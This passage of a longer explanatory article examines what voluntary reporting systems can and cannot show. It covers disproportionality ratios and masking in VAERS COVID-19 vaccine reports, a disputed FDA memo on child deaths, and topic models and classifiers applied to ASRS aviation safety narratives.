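Both databases mix voluntary and mandatory reports. Doctors and patients mostly report by choice, but manufacturers must pass on every adverse event they learn of, as The BMJ explains for VAERS. The first emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines also required vaccine providers to report every death and serious adverse event, whatever the apparent cause, according to an FDA staff review that Johnson (2026), a Republican senator from Wisconsin, released with a letter. "Serious" covers death, life-threatening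 illness, hospital admission, permanent disability and birth defects, as *Age and Gender Disparities in Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination* sets out. Providers of older vaccines had no duty that broad, so adverse events were probably more likely to be reported for the new vaccines from the start.

Outside analysts and the government also work with different records. The FDA and CDC keep two versions of VAERS, and the public one contains only initial reports, according to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises concerns that the system is not operating as intended*. If a doctor later corrects a diagnosis, the public record may still show the old one.

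Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, a Brazilian study of children and adolescents, cites a similar figure for suspected vaccine reactions: routine monitoring picks up 6% to 10% of real cases on average, and a smaller share of mild ones. These averages don't justify multiplying the reports of a particular reaction by 10 or 17, because people are much more likely to report a death than a sore arm.

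### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis avoids the need for a total. It tests whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. Here is a hypothetical database of 100,000 reports:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug under study | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 |

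Two ratios are in common use, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR):

**PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]**

**ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)**

The event appears in 2% of the reports about this drug and 0.2% of the rest, which gives a PRR of 9.9 and an ROR of 10.1. Analysts call a high ratio a signal, meaning the combination of drug and event deserves a closer look.

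A ratio of 10 means little if it depends on a single report. A regulator screening thousands of drugs for thousands of events will find many such ratios by chance. Bayesian methods therefore shrink each ratio towards one, most strongly when there are few reports. They start from the number of reports expected if the drug and event were unrelated, which is (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ the total, or 2.2 in this example.

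A simple version of shrinkage adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. One report where 0.1 was expected gives a raw ratio of 10 but a shrunken ratio of only 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5. A hundred reports where 10 were expected also give a raw ratio of 10, but shrinkage barely changes it, to 9.6. *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2022) compares more elaborate methods, which can estimate the strength of the shrinkage from the database itself. These methods flag a combination if the lower end of the plausible range for its shrunken ratio exceeds a cutoff.

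Shrinkage protects against false signals caused by chance, but not against those caused by publicity. Suppose news coverage doubles the number of people who report the event after taking the drug, so that a rises from 20 to 40, while the drug's actual risk stays the same. The PRR becomes 19.4, and the shrunken ratio rises from 7.6 to 13.7.

Such surges happen in practice. The FDA staff review warns of "stimulated reporting" when public awareness is high, and Harpaz and colleagues thought publications probably explained some of the sudden jumps they saw in VAERS scores.

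### Why the ratio is not a relative risk

A PRR of 9.9 doesn't mean that the drug makes the event 9.9 times as likely. The table contains no patients, only reports. We can see what the ROR does measure by writing each number in the table as doses × reports per dose. The doses then cancel, leaving:

**ROR = relative risk × (reporting probability for the drug ÷ for other drugs) × (reports of other events per dose for other drugs ÷ for the drug)**

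Relative risk here is the risk of the event per dose of the drug, divided by the risk per dose of other drugs. The number of doses cancels out of the reporting odds ratio (ROR), so regulators can calculate it without knowing how many people took each drug. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects every event equally. If doctors report everything about a new drug twice as often, reports of the event and of all other events double together, and the ROR stays the same. Publicity about one reaction to the drug increases reports of that reaction only, so the ROR for it rises.

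The third factor can hide a danger. Suppose the drug in the example also causes a harmless rash that brings in 9,000 more reports. The 20 dangerous events now make up 0.2% of the drug's reports, and the PRR falls from 9.9 to 0.99. The added rash reports make the signal disappear, even though the drug is now worse for patients than before.

Even a correct relative risk wouldn't prove that the drug caused the harm. People who take heart drugs have more heart attacks than people who take hay fever tablets, mostly because they already had heart disease. In 2024, an international group of specialists published READUS-PV, a guideline on how to report disproportionality studies. Readers need to know how a study was done because its result can depend on which reports the analyst chose for comparison.

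### How one vaccine can hide another

Reports about one product can also hide a signal about another, which statisticians call masking. In an example from Harpaz and colleagues, 3 of the 13 reports about product A mention some event, as do 80 of the 160 about product B and 10 of the 220 about everything else. The number of product A reports that mention the event is 0.98 times the expected number, so the two seem unconnected. Without the reports about product B, the ratio rises to 4.14.

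In 2021, VAERS was unusually vulnerable to reports about one vaccine obscuring a signal for another. It held 1.6 million reports going back to 1990, and after only 39 weeks of public data on COVID-19 vaccines, 49% of all reports mentioned one. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, which both use messenger RNA (mRNA), accounted for 87% of all reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, so each made the other's proportion of myocarditis reports look normal. Moderna's PRR for myocarditis was 1.2 in the full database, 4.98 without the reports about Pfizer's vaccine, and 8.14 after Harpaz and colleagues also removed the reports about smallpox vaccines, which can cause myocarditis too.

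Removing products by hand is impractical for a whole database, so the team tested a regression method that adjusts for other vaccines automatically. For Pfizer's vaccine and myocarditis, this method produced an average score of 5.4, compared with 1.7 for the conventional method. Most of the team worked for Oracle, whose software they used, but they confirmed the masking with the simpler ratios.

Even after unmasking, the scores did not measure risk. For Pfizer's vaccine, the regression gave pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, an average score of 7.2, higher than the score for myocarditis. But several large population studies cited in the FDA staff review found no link between mRNA vaccines and pulmonary embolism. Appendicitis scored 7.6, while a nationwide study of Pfizer's vaccine estimated a relative risk of 1.4.

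Masking later became a political issue. Johnson's letter states that senior FDA officials received an analysis in March 2021 showing 49 cases of "extreme masking" and about 25 previously undetected signals, including Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. The FDA kept its older method. An investigation in The BMJ in September 2026 claimed that officials had suppressed experts' warnings. Tribe (2026), in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, quotes Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccinologist in Auckland, who thought the claim deserved serious scrutiny. She added that one algorithm's failure did not mean the whole safety system had collapsed, since other analyses of VAERS and other monitoring systems identified myocarditis during 2021.

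Whether a method counts as missing a signal also depends on the cutoff. Harpaz and colleagues counted a signal when the lower end of the range exceeded 1, and the conventional method met that standard for Bell's palsy early on. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS reports, used a cutoff of 2 for the same kind of score. The conventional scores for Bell's palsy averaged 1.7 for Pfizer's vaccine and 1.2 for Moderna's, so they would usually have fallen short of that cutoff.

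The same study shows how a strict rule can miss a raised risk. It counted a signal only when four methods agreed. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine had a reporting odds ratio of 1.66 (95% interval 1.52 to 1.82) for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but it met only some of the four criteria and so did not count as a signal. Monitoring that did not depend on voluntary reports had already found a raised risk.

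### Two signals that later studies confirmed

In July 1999, the CDC described 15 infants, all reported to VAERS, who had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. As CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026) recounts, the CDC considered the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants found that the vaccine increased the risk of intussusception, and RotaShield left the market within months. The CDC later estimated one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

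That figure could not have been calculated from the 15 reports, because nobody knew how likely a case was to be reported. The reports justified the pause because waiting a few months for better evidence risked less harm than continuing to give a vaccine that might be injuring infants.

Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was a similar case, with far more reports. Health authorities overseas noticed the problem in early 2021. In VAERS, the scores that Harpaz and colleagues calculated were not elevated until late May, when they rose sharply as younger people became eligible. Myocarditis after these vaccines mainly affects young males, so analysts who combined all ages in the first months were looking mostly at people at low risk. Combining all traffic at Washington National had similarly hidden the helicopter problem. By October 1, VAERS held 4,690 reports of myocarditis after an mRNA vaccine,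 3,515 for Pfizer's and 1,175 for Moderna's.

Researchers then measured the risk in populations where they knew how many people had been vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises several of these studies. In South Korea, 3.7 million adolescents received 8.1 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, and national surveillance confirmed 184 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, or about one case per 44,000 doses and one per 20,000 adolescents. These rates aren't exact measures of the vaccine's risk, because some of the 184 would have fallen ill anyway and doctors may have missed mild cases. A study of 5.1 million children in England accounted for background cases and found a small excess of myocarditis in adolescents after the second dose, but no excess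 in children aged 5 to 11.

Neither result can be inferred directly from the 4,690 reports, which covered all ages and an unknown fraction of cases. The three-to-one ratio between the two vaccines also doesn't show that Pfizer's carried more risk, because it doesn't account for how many doses of each went to young males.

### The 2025 memo on children's deaths

*Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025) is an email that Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, sent to his staff on November 28, 2025. Prasad wrote that, according to FDA staff, at least ten children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He included deaths whose link to vaccination staff considered likely, probable or possible, and called the number "certainly an underestimate" because of under-reporting.

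The memo contained no data, and it omitted the children's ages and whether they had already been ill, according to CBS News' *FDA official, without providing data, claims link*. Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, expected the attributions to be debatable because such cases are often complex, HealthDay's *FDA memo claims COVID vaccine tied to 10 child deaths* reported. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, replied that it would soon release data confirming that the vaccine had caused children's deaths, according to Healthbeat's *Inside the FDA’s vaccine uproar* (2025), which also included experts' objections that VAERS is only an early warning system.

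Prasad had sent the memo before FDA scientists finished their analysis, as Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief’s memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* revealed. Their review, dated December 5, became public when Johnson released it in May 2026. The scientists had searched VAERS for every reported death of an American under 18 after a COVID-19 vaccine and found 96. They read the available medical records and autopsy reports, consulted a paediatric cardiologist about the heart cases, and agreed on a category for each death:

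| Category | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the death | 0 |
| Probable | Another explanation is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | 5 |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, or other causes are plausible | 62 |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory | 27 |

The probable cases included a seven-year-old boy with no significant medical history, who developed a fever 12 days after his first dose and died two days later. The autopsy found myocarditis, and laboratory tests found none of the viruses that commonly cause it. A 13-year-old girl whose heart was also severely inflamed went into the "possible" group because tests found parvovirus B19, which can cause fatal myocarditis.

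CIDRAP objects that Prasad counted "possible" deaths as caused by vaccination, although "possible" means that another explanation may be equally likely. The objection is correct. It also undermines the claim that the count is an underestimate, because only deaths that vaccination caused count towards a minimum. If vaccination caused the two probable deaths and none of the five possible ones, the minimum is two.

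Johnson later produced evidence for the original figure. According to a statement from his office that WisPolitics published, FDA staff at first judged ten deaths to be probably or possibly connected to the vaccines, and discussed lowering the number before they finished the review. Tracy Beth Høeg, who had begun the investigation as an FDA adviser, defended the count of ten in *New information on 10 deaths in children* (2026). If staff did start with ten, Prasad did not invent the number. But "because of" was still wrong, since a "possible" link to the vaccines was no more certain before the revision than after it.

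Staff may have changed their minds for political or medical reasons, and the published documents don't show which. The review's table of contents lists six possible deaths but its text lists five, so at least one classification apparently changed late. The reviewers warn that experts given the same records often disagree and that no method of judging causes case by case has proved reliable. A change from ten to seven is within the disagreement they describe.

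Johnson's letter cites 39,077 deaths reported to VAERS worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, 24% within two days. It adds that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events reach VAERS, so nobody knows how many people died. The 1% figure comes from a 2010 report about adverse events in general, but American vaccine providers were legally required to report deaths under the emergency authorisations. The timing is also weak evidence that the vaccines caused the deaths. A family is much more likely to connect a death with a vaccine given the day before than with one given months earlier, so reports would cluster in the first days even if deaths did not.

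A background rate shows how many deaths to expect by coincidence. The FDA review puts sudden cardiac death among people under 35 at 0.3 to 3.6 per 100,000 a year. If 20 million children each had two doses, we would expect between 5 and 55 such deaths in the two weeks after each dose, combined, even if the vaccine caused none. This calculation can't rule out the vaccine as a cause, because myocarditis causes only some sudden cardiac deaths and an autopsy can exclude other causes. But it does show why the count of seven heart deaths with plausible timing proves little by itself, and the seven-year-old's test results are better evidence.

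The reports cannot provide a death rate either. CIDRAP compares the seven deaths with the more than 138 million doses distributed of the products labelled for children, but notes that doses distributed are not a true denominator. Those doses were also for children under 12, while six of the seven who died were 13 or older, so dividing seven by 138 million would mostly compare deaths in one age group with doses intended for another.

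VAERS may still have revealed deaths from vaccine-associated myocarditis that other studies could not. None of 333 young patients with the condition at 38 American hospitals died of heart causes, none of the 184 Korean patients died, and none of 558 patients in France died in hospital. But studies of hospital patients leave out children who die before they get there, and an outcome rarer than one in several hundred cases can easily be absent from groups this size. A reporting system that covers a whole country can pick up such deaths. Based on the reports, the FDA reviewers recommended that the labels of mRNA vaccines warn of myocarditis with fatal outcomes, though they declined to estimate a rate.

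The recommendation included a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. In December 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would not add one, according to California Insider's *FDA Not Adding ‘Black Box’ Warning to COVID-19 Vaccines*. In a second letter in June 2026, Johnson (2026) complained that the CDC had instead given Pfizer contracts worth about $1.24 billion for more vaccine.

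Research that might help settle such arguments has become harder to publish. FDA scientists had to withdraw two studies of COVID-19 vaccine safety that journals had accepted, according to CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe*. An HHS spokesman said the data did not support the studies' broad conclusions.

### Paying for reports and searching them with AI

On October 8, 2026, HHS (2026) announced measures to strengthen research and reporting on vaccine injuries, including a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report health problems after vaccination and an updated VAERS that accepts reports from a phone. HHS also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, notes that the initiative's leader, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is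 a vaccine sceptic.

CIDRAP's article on the plan supports the easier form but objects that payment will increase recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured. That is very likely, just as legal protection leads more pilots to report to ASRS. The effect on disproportionality scores is harder to predict. The ratios would not change if payment doubled reports of every event after every vaccine, but if doctors mainly reported more of the reactions they had heard about in the news, the ratios for those reactions would rise. In either case, analysts could no longer compare the number of reports before and after payments began.

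HHS also plans to require electronic health records to capture adverse events related to vaccines. This could be the most useful of the measures if the records showed who was vaccinated and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a link, because analysts could then calculate rates of illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If doctors instead had to flag suspected vaccine injuries, the records would have the same selection bias as VAERS.

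Early in 2026, journalists reported that HHS was building an AI tool to generate hypotheses about vaccine injuries from VAERS reports. The tool is not among the four October measures that CIDRAP lists. Software that analyzes the written narratives could detect combinations of symptoms that the standard codes split up, and a few genuine reports are enough to generate a hypothesis. But the same reports can't then be used to test it. If publicity had produced a cluster of similar reports, the tool would find the cluster, and a second search of VAERS would find it again. Testing the hypothesis would still require comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people, as the CDC did in 1999.

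## Topic models of aviation narratives

A topic model, like the tool HHS was building for vaccine reports, can search more narratives than anyone has time to read. In *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety*, Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies that used software to analyse aviation text, more than half of them with ASRS data. The most common methods were the standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), and deep learning, each used in 23% of the studies. Some researchers go on to describe how often hazards occur or whether they are growing, but a topic model can't show either on its own.

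### How the software finds topics

LDA ignores the order of the words in a narrative and works only with how often each one appears. A topic is a probability distribution over words. A topic about fatigue gives "sleep" and "duty" high probabilities and "runway" a low one. Each narrative is a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% fatigue and 30% taxiing. The model assumes that the writer produced each word by drawing a topic at random from this mixture, then drawing a word at random from that topic. The chance that any given word in the narrative is "sleep" is therefore

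**sum over all topics of (topic's share of the narrative × probability of "sleep" in that topic)**

Suppose "sleep" has a probability of 4% in the fatigue topic and 0.1% in the taxiing topic. In a narrative that is 70% fatigue and 30% taxiing, its probability is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 2.8%, so we would expect the word about six times in 200 words.

Topic models assume that each narrative mixes several topics and that each word is drawn from one of them. This is not how people write reports, but the assumption lets software infer the topics from the words. One common method starts by assigning every word in every narrative to a random topic. It then repeatedly reassigns each word, favouring topics that are already common in that narrative and already contain that word. Words that tend to appear together gradually end up in the same topic. The output is a list of word probabilities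 for each topic and an estimated mixture of topics for each narrative. An analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand and name them afterwards.

In LDA, every narrative's mixture comes from the same distribution, whatever the year or type of flight. The structural topic model lets the mixture depend on covariates, which are known facts about each record, such as its year. Leaving out some detail, it assumes for each topic that

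**log (topic's share ÷ share of a reference topic) = baseline + effect of year + effects of other covariates + random variation**

A positive effect of year means that later narratives tend to devote more of their words to the topic, relative to the reference topic. The model can also let a topic's vocabulary vary, for instance if pilots mention rain more often when describing landings than takeoffs.

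### Why a growing topic need not be a growing hazard

Researchers usually summarise a topic by its average proportion, the mean of its share across all narratives. This estimates how much of the reported text is about a theme. If 100 of 1,000 narratives discuss fatigue and each gives it 40% of its words, the average proportion is 4%, although 10% of the reports concern fatigue. Neither figure is the share of all events that involve fatigue, because unreported events are left out, or the rate of such events per flight, because flights are not counted.

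Trends in topic proportions can mislead. Suppose for simplicity that every narrative has only one topic, so that a topic's average proportion equals its share of reports. In year one, 100 of 1,000 reports concern fatigue. A campaign then doubles the probability that fatigue events are reported, while the events themselves stay the same. In year two, 200 of 1,100 reports concern fatigue, and its share has risen from 10% to 18%. All other topics appear to decline, so altitude deviations with 200 reports in both years would fall from 20% to 18%.

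The standard 95% confidence interval for the rise in fatigue's share runs from 5.2 to 11.1 percentage points, so an analyst would call the increase highly significant. A structural topic model would give a somewhat wider interval if it also allowed for uncertainty about each narrative's topic mixture. But neither interval allows for a change in who reports, because both are calculated only from filed narratives. As in Meng's big data paradox, ten times as many reports in both years would narrow the interval to between 7.3 and 9.1 points without removing the bias.

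An analyst could instead start by judging how much reporting might have changed. If the probability that a fatigue event is reported might have changed by anything from a halving to a doubling, then a doubling of reports is consistent with anything from no change in fatigue events to a quadrupling. That range is much wider than the model's interval, but it contains the true change if the judgement about reporting is right.

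### What researchers concluded from their topics

Kuhn (2018), in *Using structural topic modeling to identify latent topics and trends*, applied the structural model to incident reports. His conference version, *Topics and Trends in Incident Reports* (2017), covers ASRS records from January 2010 to April 2015, with time, phase of flight and type of operation as covariates. Kuhn compared models with between 6 and 100 topics, looking for topics whose main words often occur together and rarely occur in other topics. He found no clearly correct number and chose 17, which did a little better than its neighbours. These are five of the 17, with Kuhn's labels:

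| Label | Most probable words | Average proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors | get, time, just, said, need | 10.7% |
| Airspace | aircraft, control, traffic, sector, airspace | 8.2% |
| Smoke, fire | land, emergency, airport, fire, declare | 6.4% |
| Fatigue | flight, plan, dispatch, crew, hour | 5.7% |
| Engine, oil, pressure | engine, pressure, cabin, start, oil | 3.4% |

The words in the table cast doubt on some of the labels. "Get", "just" and "said" appear in any conversational account, and the words that best distinguished the human factors topic from the others included "thing", "think" and "realize". This topic, the largest in the database, may therefore reflect a chatty, reflective way of writing as much as any kind of error. The fatigue topic did contain "sleep" and "duty", but its most probable words suggest that it also included ordinary problems with flight plans and dispatchers,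 so its 5.7% share is a doubtful measure even of how much people wrote about being tired.

Kuhn found air traffic control topics "surprisingly common". The distinctive words of the airspace topic included "datablock" and "dside", which are controllers' jargon. The new channel for controllers' reports opened just before his data begin, and may partly explain why these topics were so common.

He concluded only that no single mechanical issue appeared frequently in the reports. Even this depends on how the model divides the text. The model happened to keep human factors as one topic but split mechanical matters into four, about engines, fuel systems and landing gear, maintenance faults and mechanics' work. Those four topics add up to 16.2%, more than human factors.

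His conclusion that smoke and fire were relatively insignificant for private aircraft is harder to accept. Smoke and fire took up a smaller share of the text about private flights than of the text about passenger flights, but passenger flights have cabin crew who can notice fumes and report them. The comparison also does not account for exposure.

In the structural model, the air traffic control topic also rose in spring and summer and fell in autumn, except in 2013. Kuhn asked whether he had misunderstood the topic or found something real about those months, and said somebody would need to read the reports to find out. He did not claim that such incidents were seasonal. Seasonal changes in traffic or in who files reports could produce the same pattern.

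Kuhn fitted a separate seven-topic model to reports from San Francisco, and visual approaches made up the largest topic, at 22%. Two approach paths over the San Mateo Bridge, the Quiet Bridge Visual and the Tip Toe Visual, stood out among the common phrases. Many aircraft arriving there pass over the bridge, so crews could mention these approaches often even if they are no riskier than others. Kuhn presented the result as a way for an outsider to learn quickly what local experts already know, but conceded that the method did not provide enough detail to act on.

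Robinson (2019) used LDA to follow topics in ASRS reports over time and had subject experts review them. *Does the Choice of Topic Modeling Technique Impact the Interpretation* (2025) credits that study with identifying trends in safety concerns. Such a study can follow the concerns that people report. Experts can judge whether a topic makes sense and whether its rise coincides with something known, such as a new procedure, but they can't tell from the narratives how many similar events went unreported.

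*AI-Driven Modeling of Near-Mid-Air Collisions* (2026) is less cautious. It fits seven topics to 13,111 ASRS records of near midair collisions from 1988 to 2025. Because 82.5% of the records describe weather clear enough to fly by sight and 78.8% describe daylight, it concludes that near midair collisions are most likely in clear weather and daytime. But a pilot in cloud may never see the other aircraft, and so would not report the encounter. Pilots of small aircraft also do most of their flying in clear weather. The study mentions that traffic is heavier then, but it lacks the flying hours for each kind of weather needed to calculate rates. It also describes the 15,000 encounters near Washington as "reported", although they came from radar.

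The study's trend in near midair collision reports has a better basis than most. Reports declined after airliners adopted collision-avoidance equipment in the 1990s and rose again from about 2015, a rise the study links to drones. NASA has at times published every report of a near midair collision. If it did so throughout the period, its selection of reports can't have caused either change, though changes in pilots' willingness to report still could have.

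*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses ASRS reports to generate possible accidents, and warns that these reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived. By contrast, *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2022) introduces occurrence reporting as a common way to gain insight into the "prevalence of hazards", but inferring prevalence from reports needs defending.

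### Whether the topics match experts' groupings

Most studies judge topics by their top words, which doesn't test whether the model grouped the right narratives. Paradis, Kazman and colleagues (2020) tested this grouping directly in *Augmenting Topic Finding in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*. They used 30 sets of 50 records that ASRS analysts had already assembled, each on one theme or from one kind of reporter. They mixed two sets at a time, 435 pairs in all, and used a fast version of LDA to divide each pair's 100 narratives into two topics.

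They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the model and the analysts agree on whether each pair of narratives belongs in the same group. A perfect match scores 1 and random sorting scores about 0. The last column of the table below shows how many of the 100 narratives would have to be in the wrong group to produce each score, if the errors were split evenly between the two sets.

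| Set | Average score against the other 29 sets | Equivalent number misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance reports | 0.81 | 5 |
| Flight attendant reports | 0.73 | 7 |
| Altitude deviations | 0.38 | 19 |
| Airline crew fatigue | 0.34 | 21 |
| Commuter and corporate crew fatigue | 0.31 | 22 |
| Problems of crew cooperation in the cockpit | 0.26 | 24 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The model separated controllers' reports perfectly from flight attendants' reports, but it did no better than chance at separating reports of commuter and corporate fatigue from reports about emergency medical flights. Some of these failures are due to the test itself, since a report from a tired air ambulance crew could belong in both sets. Paradis and colleagues do not claim that the analysts' groupings are the only correct ones, but they still concluded that performance varied too much for practical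 use. The test was also easier than real work, in which nobody knows the number of topics in advance.

The two sets that were easiest to separate each come largely from one profession. Mechanics and flight attendants have their own vocabulary, whereas tired pilots use much the same words as other pilots. If topics tend to follow professions, a reporting scheme that reaches one profession will increase the proportion of that profession's topic, regardless of any change in the hazards that profession faces.

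Researchers have also compared different kinds of topic model, often using a coherence score, which measures how strongly a topic's main words go together in text. *Does the Choice of Topic Modeling Technique Impact the Interpretation* tested four methods on 53,275 Australian occurrence records from 2013 to 2023. In *Exploring Aviation Incident Narratives Using Topic Modeling and Clustering Techniques*, Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same methods on about 36,000 NTSB investigations. Neither collection comes from a voluntary reporting system like ASRS, but the texts are similar enough to be informative.

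| Method | Coherence, Australian records | Coherence, NTSB records |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.799 | 0.437 |
| Probabilistic latent semantic analysis | 0.763 | 0.583 |
| LDA | 0.439 | 0.597 |
| Latent semantic analysis | not tested | 0.542 |
| BERTopic, which groups narratives by meaning using a language model | 0.264 | not tested |

Matrix factorisation was best on the Australian records and worst on the American ones. Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Topic Modeling of Aviation Safety Reports*, used a third collection and preferred BERTopic, which had ranked last on the Australian records. *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (2025) also suggests that the best method depends on the dataset. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method that works on one dataset will work on another.

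The choice of topic-modelling method affects which hazards appear. With the NTSB records, probabilistic latent semantic analysis produced a topic that the researchers labelled bird strikes. None of the ten topics from LDA had that label, nor did any topic from the other two methods. Depending on the method, someone comparing topic proportions could find that bird strikes were a major theme of the same investigations or find no sign of them.

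Coherence scores measure how well a topic's words belong together, so they can't show what share of events pilots report. A bird strike topic would score just as well if pilots reported one strike in a hundred as if they reported all of them. For the Australian study, two aviation safety specialists reviewed some of the results and recognised the themes from matrix factorisation. But they reviewed only 10% of the topics, and that method had produced ten. One topic also dominated the results of probabilistic latent semantic analysis, which, according to the study, could be a real theme or an artefact of the model.

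### Changes that come from the text

Topic proportions could change even if the same people reported the same events every year, because they might describe those events differently. If a new form asked pilots how they had slept, and the share of words about fatigue in the 100 fatigue narratives from the earlier example then rose from 40% to 60%, the average fatigue proportion would rise from 4% to 6%.

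The usual average of topic proportions gives every narrative the same weight, but pooling all the words gives long narratives more. If 100 fatigue narratives have 600 words each and 900 others have 200 each, fatigue accounts for 10% of the narratives and 25% of the text. Short narratives also give the model little evidence, so its estimate of their topic mixture stays close to the average for the whole collection.

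Analysts' edits also affect the wording of the narratives. The most common three-word phrase Kuhn found was "air carrier x", with 1,096 occurrences. It is presumably the analysts' placeholder for an airline's name, and a topic model will treat it as part of the story unless the researcher removes it. Paradis and colleagues consider the effect of editing small because NASA tries to leave the narratives otherwise unchanged. But analysts write the short synopses from scratch, so a topic model of the synopses reflects the analysts' vocabulary.

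Reporters' vocabulary changes too. One of the distinctive words in Kuhn's weather topic was "recat", the short name for a new FAA scheme for spacing aircraft to avoid each other's wake. As the scheme spread, pilots and controllers had a new word for a hazard that already existed. The model of near midair collisions covers 37 years, so it has to fit narratives written before small drones were common as well as later ones that mention them often. It put drones in the same topic as helicopters and gliders, so the topic could grow because of drones even while encounters with gliders declined.

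Topic proportions must add up to 100%, so their average falls as the number of topics rises, from 5.9% with 17 topics to 2.6% with 38, another number that Kuhn found promising. Fatigue could fall from 5.7% to half that just because the analyst chose more topics. Proportions from studies with different numbers of topics are therefore not comparable, and a topic that splits in two may drop in the ranking even if its two parts together cover the same words as before.

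LDA usually starts from random assignments, so two runs on the same narratives can produce different topics. Paradis and colleagues found that none of the three display tools they examined measured this instability. An analyst can fit the model many times, match up the similar topics and publish the range of proportions for each. If the fatigue topic's proportion varies between 4% and 8% from run to run, a rise from 5% to 6% between years is weak evidence of a real change. This check requires only computing time, but it can't detect a change in reporting, because that would affect every run.

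### Finding themes without a category

Topic models are better suited to finding hazards than to counting them. Database categories record the hazards that somebody thought of in advance, and Tanguy, Tulechki and colleagues (2016) point out in *Natural Language Processing for Aviation Safety Reports* that a fixed list can miss emerging threats. A classifier trained on labelled examples has the same limitation, since it can only assign the labels it was given. However, topic models gave Tanguy and colleagues mixed results on reports that already had codes.

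The pandemic provided a test of topic modeling. Paradis, Kazman and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Emerging Safety Threats Through Topic Modeling*, fitted topics to the 2020 ASRS reports and linked similar topics into timelines. COVID-19 appeared among the top words of some timelines, although no one had created a category for it. Those timelines contained more than 70% of the 1,213 reports that ASRS analysts had separately identified by hand as related to COVID-19.

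This case was favourable because the disease brought a new word that reporters used constantly, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A new hazard that pilots describe in ordinary words, such as a confusing cockpit display, would be harder to spot. Still, missing up to 30% of the reports matters little here, because an analyst who finds a few hundred similar narratives can search for the rest.

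Researchers have tried to make the groupings more useful by guiding the model. In *Assessing the Use of UAS-Related Terms in ASRS Using Seed Topic Modeling*, experts supply drone-related words, and the model searches for narratives that resemble them. *A Survey Protocol to Assess Meaningfulness and Usefulness of Automated Topic Finding* describes how to ask people whether the topics help them, which is a more relevant test than coherence if the topics are meant to direct their reading.

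Reading the narratives remains necessary because a topic label contains little of the story. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that assigning a topic to a report does not necessarily identify the individual events in it or how one led to another. A narrative that is 60% fatigue and 40% altitude could describe a tired crew that climbed too high, or a crew that lost sleep after climbing too high.

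## Classifiers and language models applied to safety reports

A classifier, unlike a topic model, sorts reports into categories the analyst has chosen beforehand. It may learn the categories from reports that people have labelled or, if it is a large language model, from a written description in the prompt.

A classifier can produce a figure such as "13.5% of last year's reports concerned fatigue," which looks more like a safety statistic than a topic proportion does. The figure may still be a poor guide to how often fatigue events happen, because the classifier can mislabel reports and the reports can misrepresent events. An analyst can measure and correct the mislabeling by reading enough of the reports, but reading them won't reveal how they misrepresent events.

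### Two errors in one percentage

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of reports about the hazard that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other reports that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true share of reports about the hazard, then

**share flagged = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate**

Suppose that 5% of 100,000 reports concern the hazard, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 4,000 of the 5,000 relevant reports and 9,500 of the other 95,000. Counting the flags, a method called classify-and-count, gives 13,500 reports, or 13.5%. Most of the flags are wrong, because even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when 95% of the reports are about something else.

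Solving the equation for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

***p* = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

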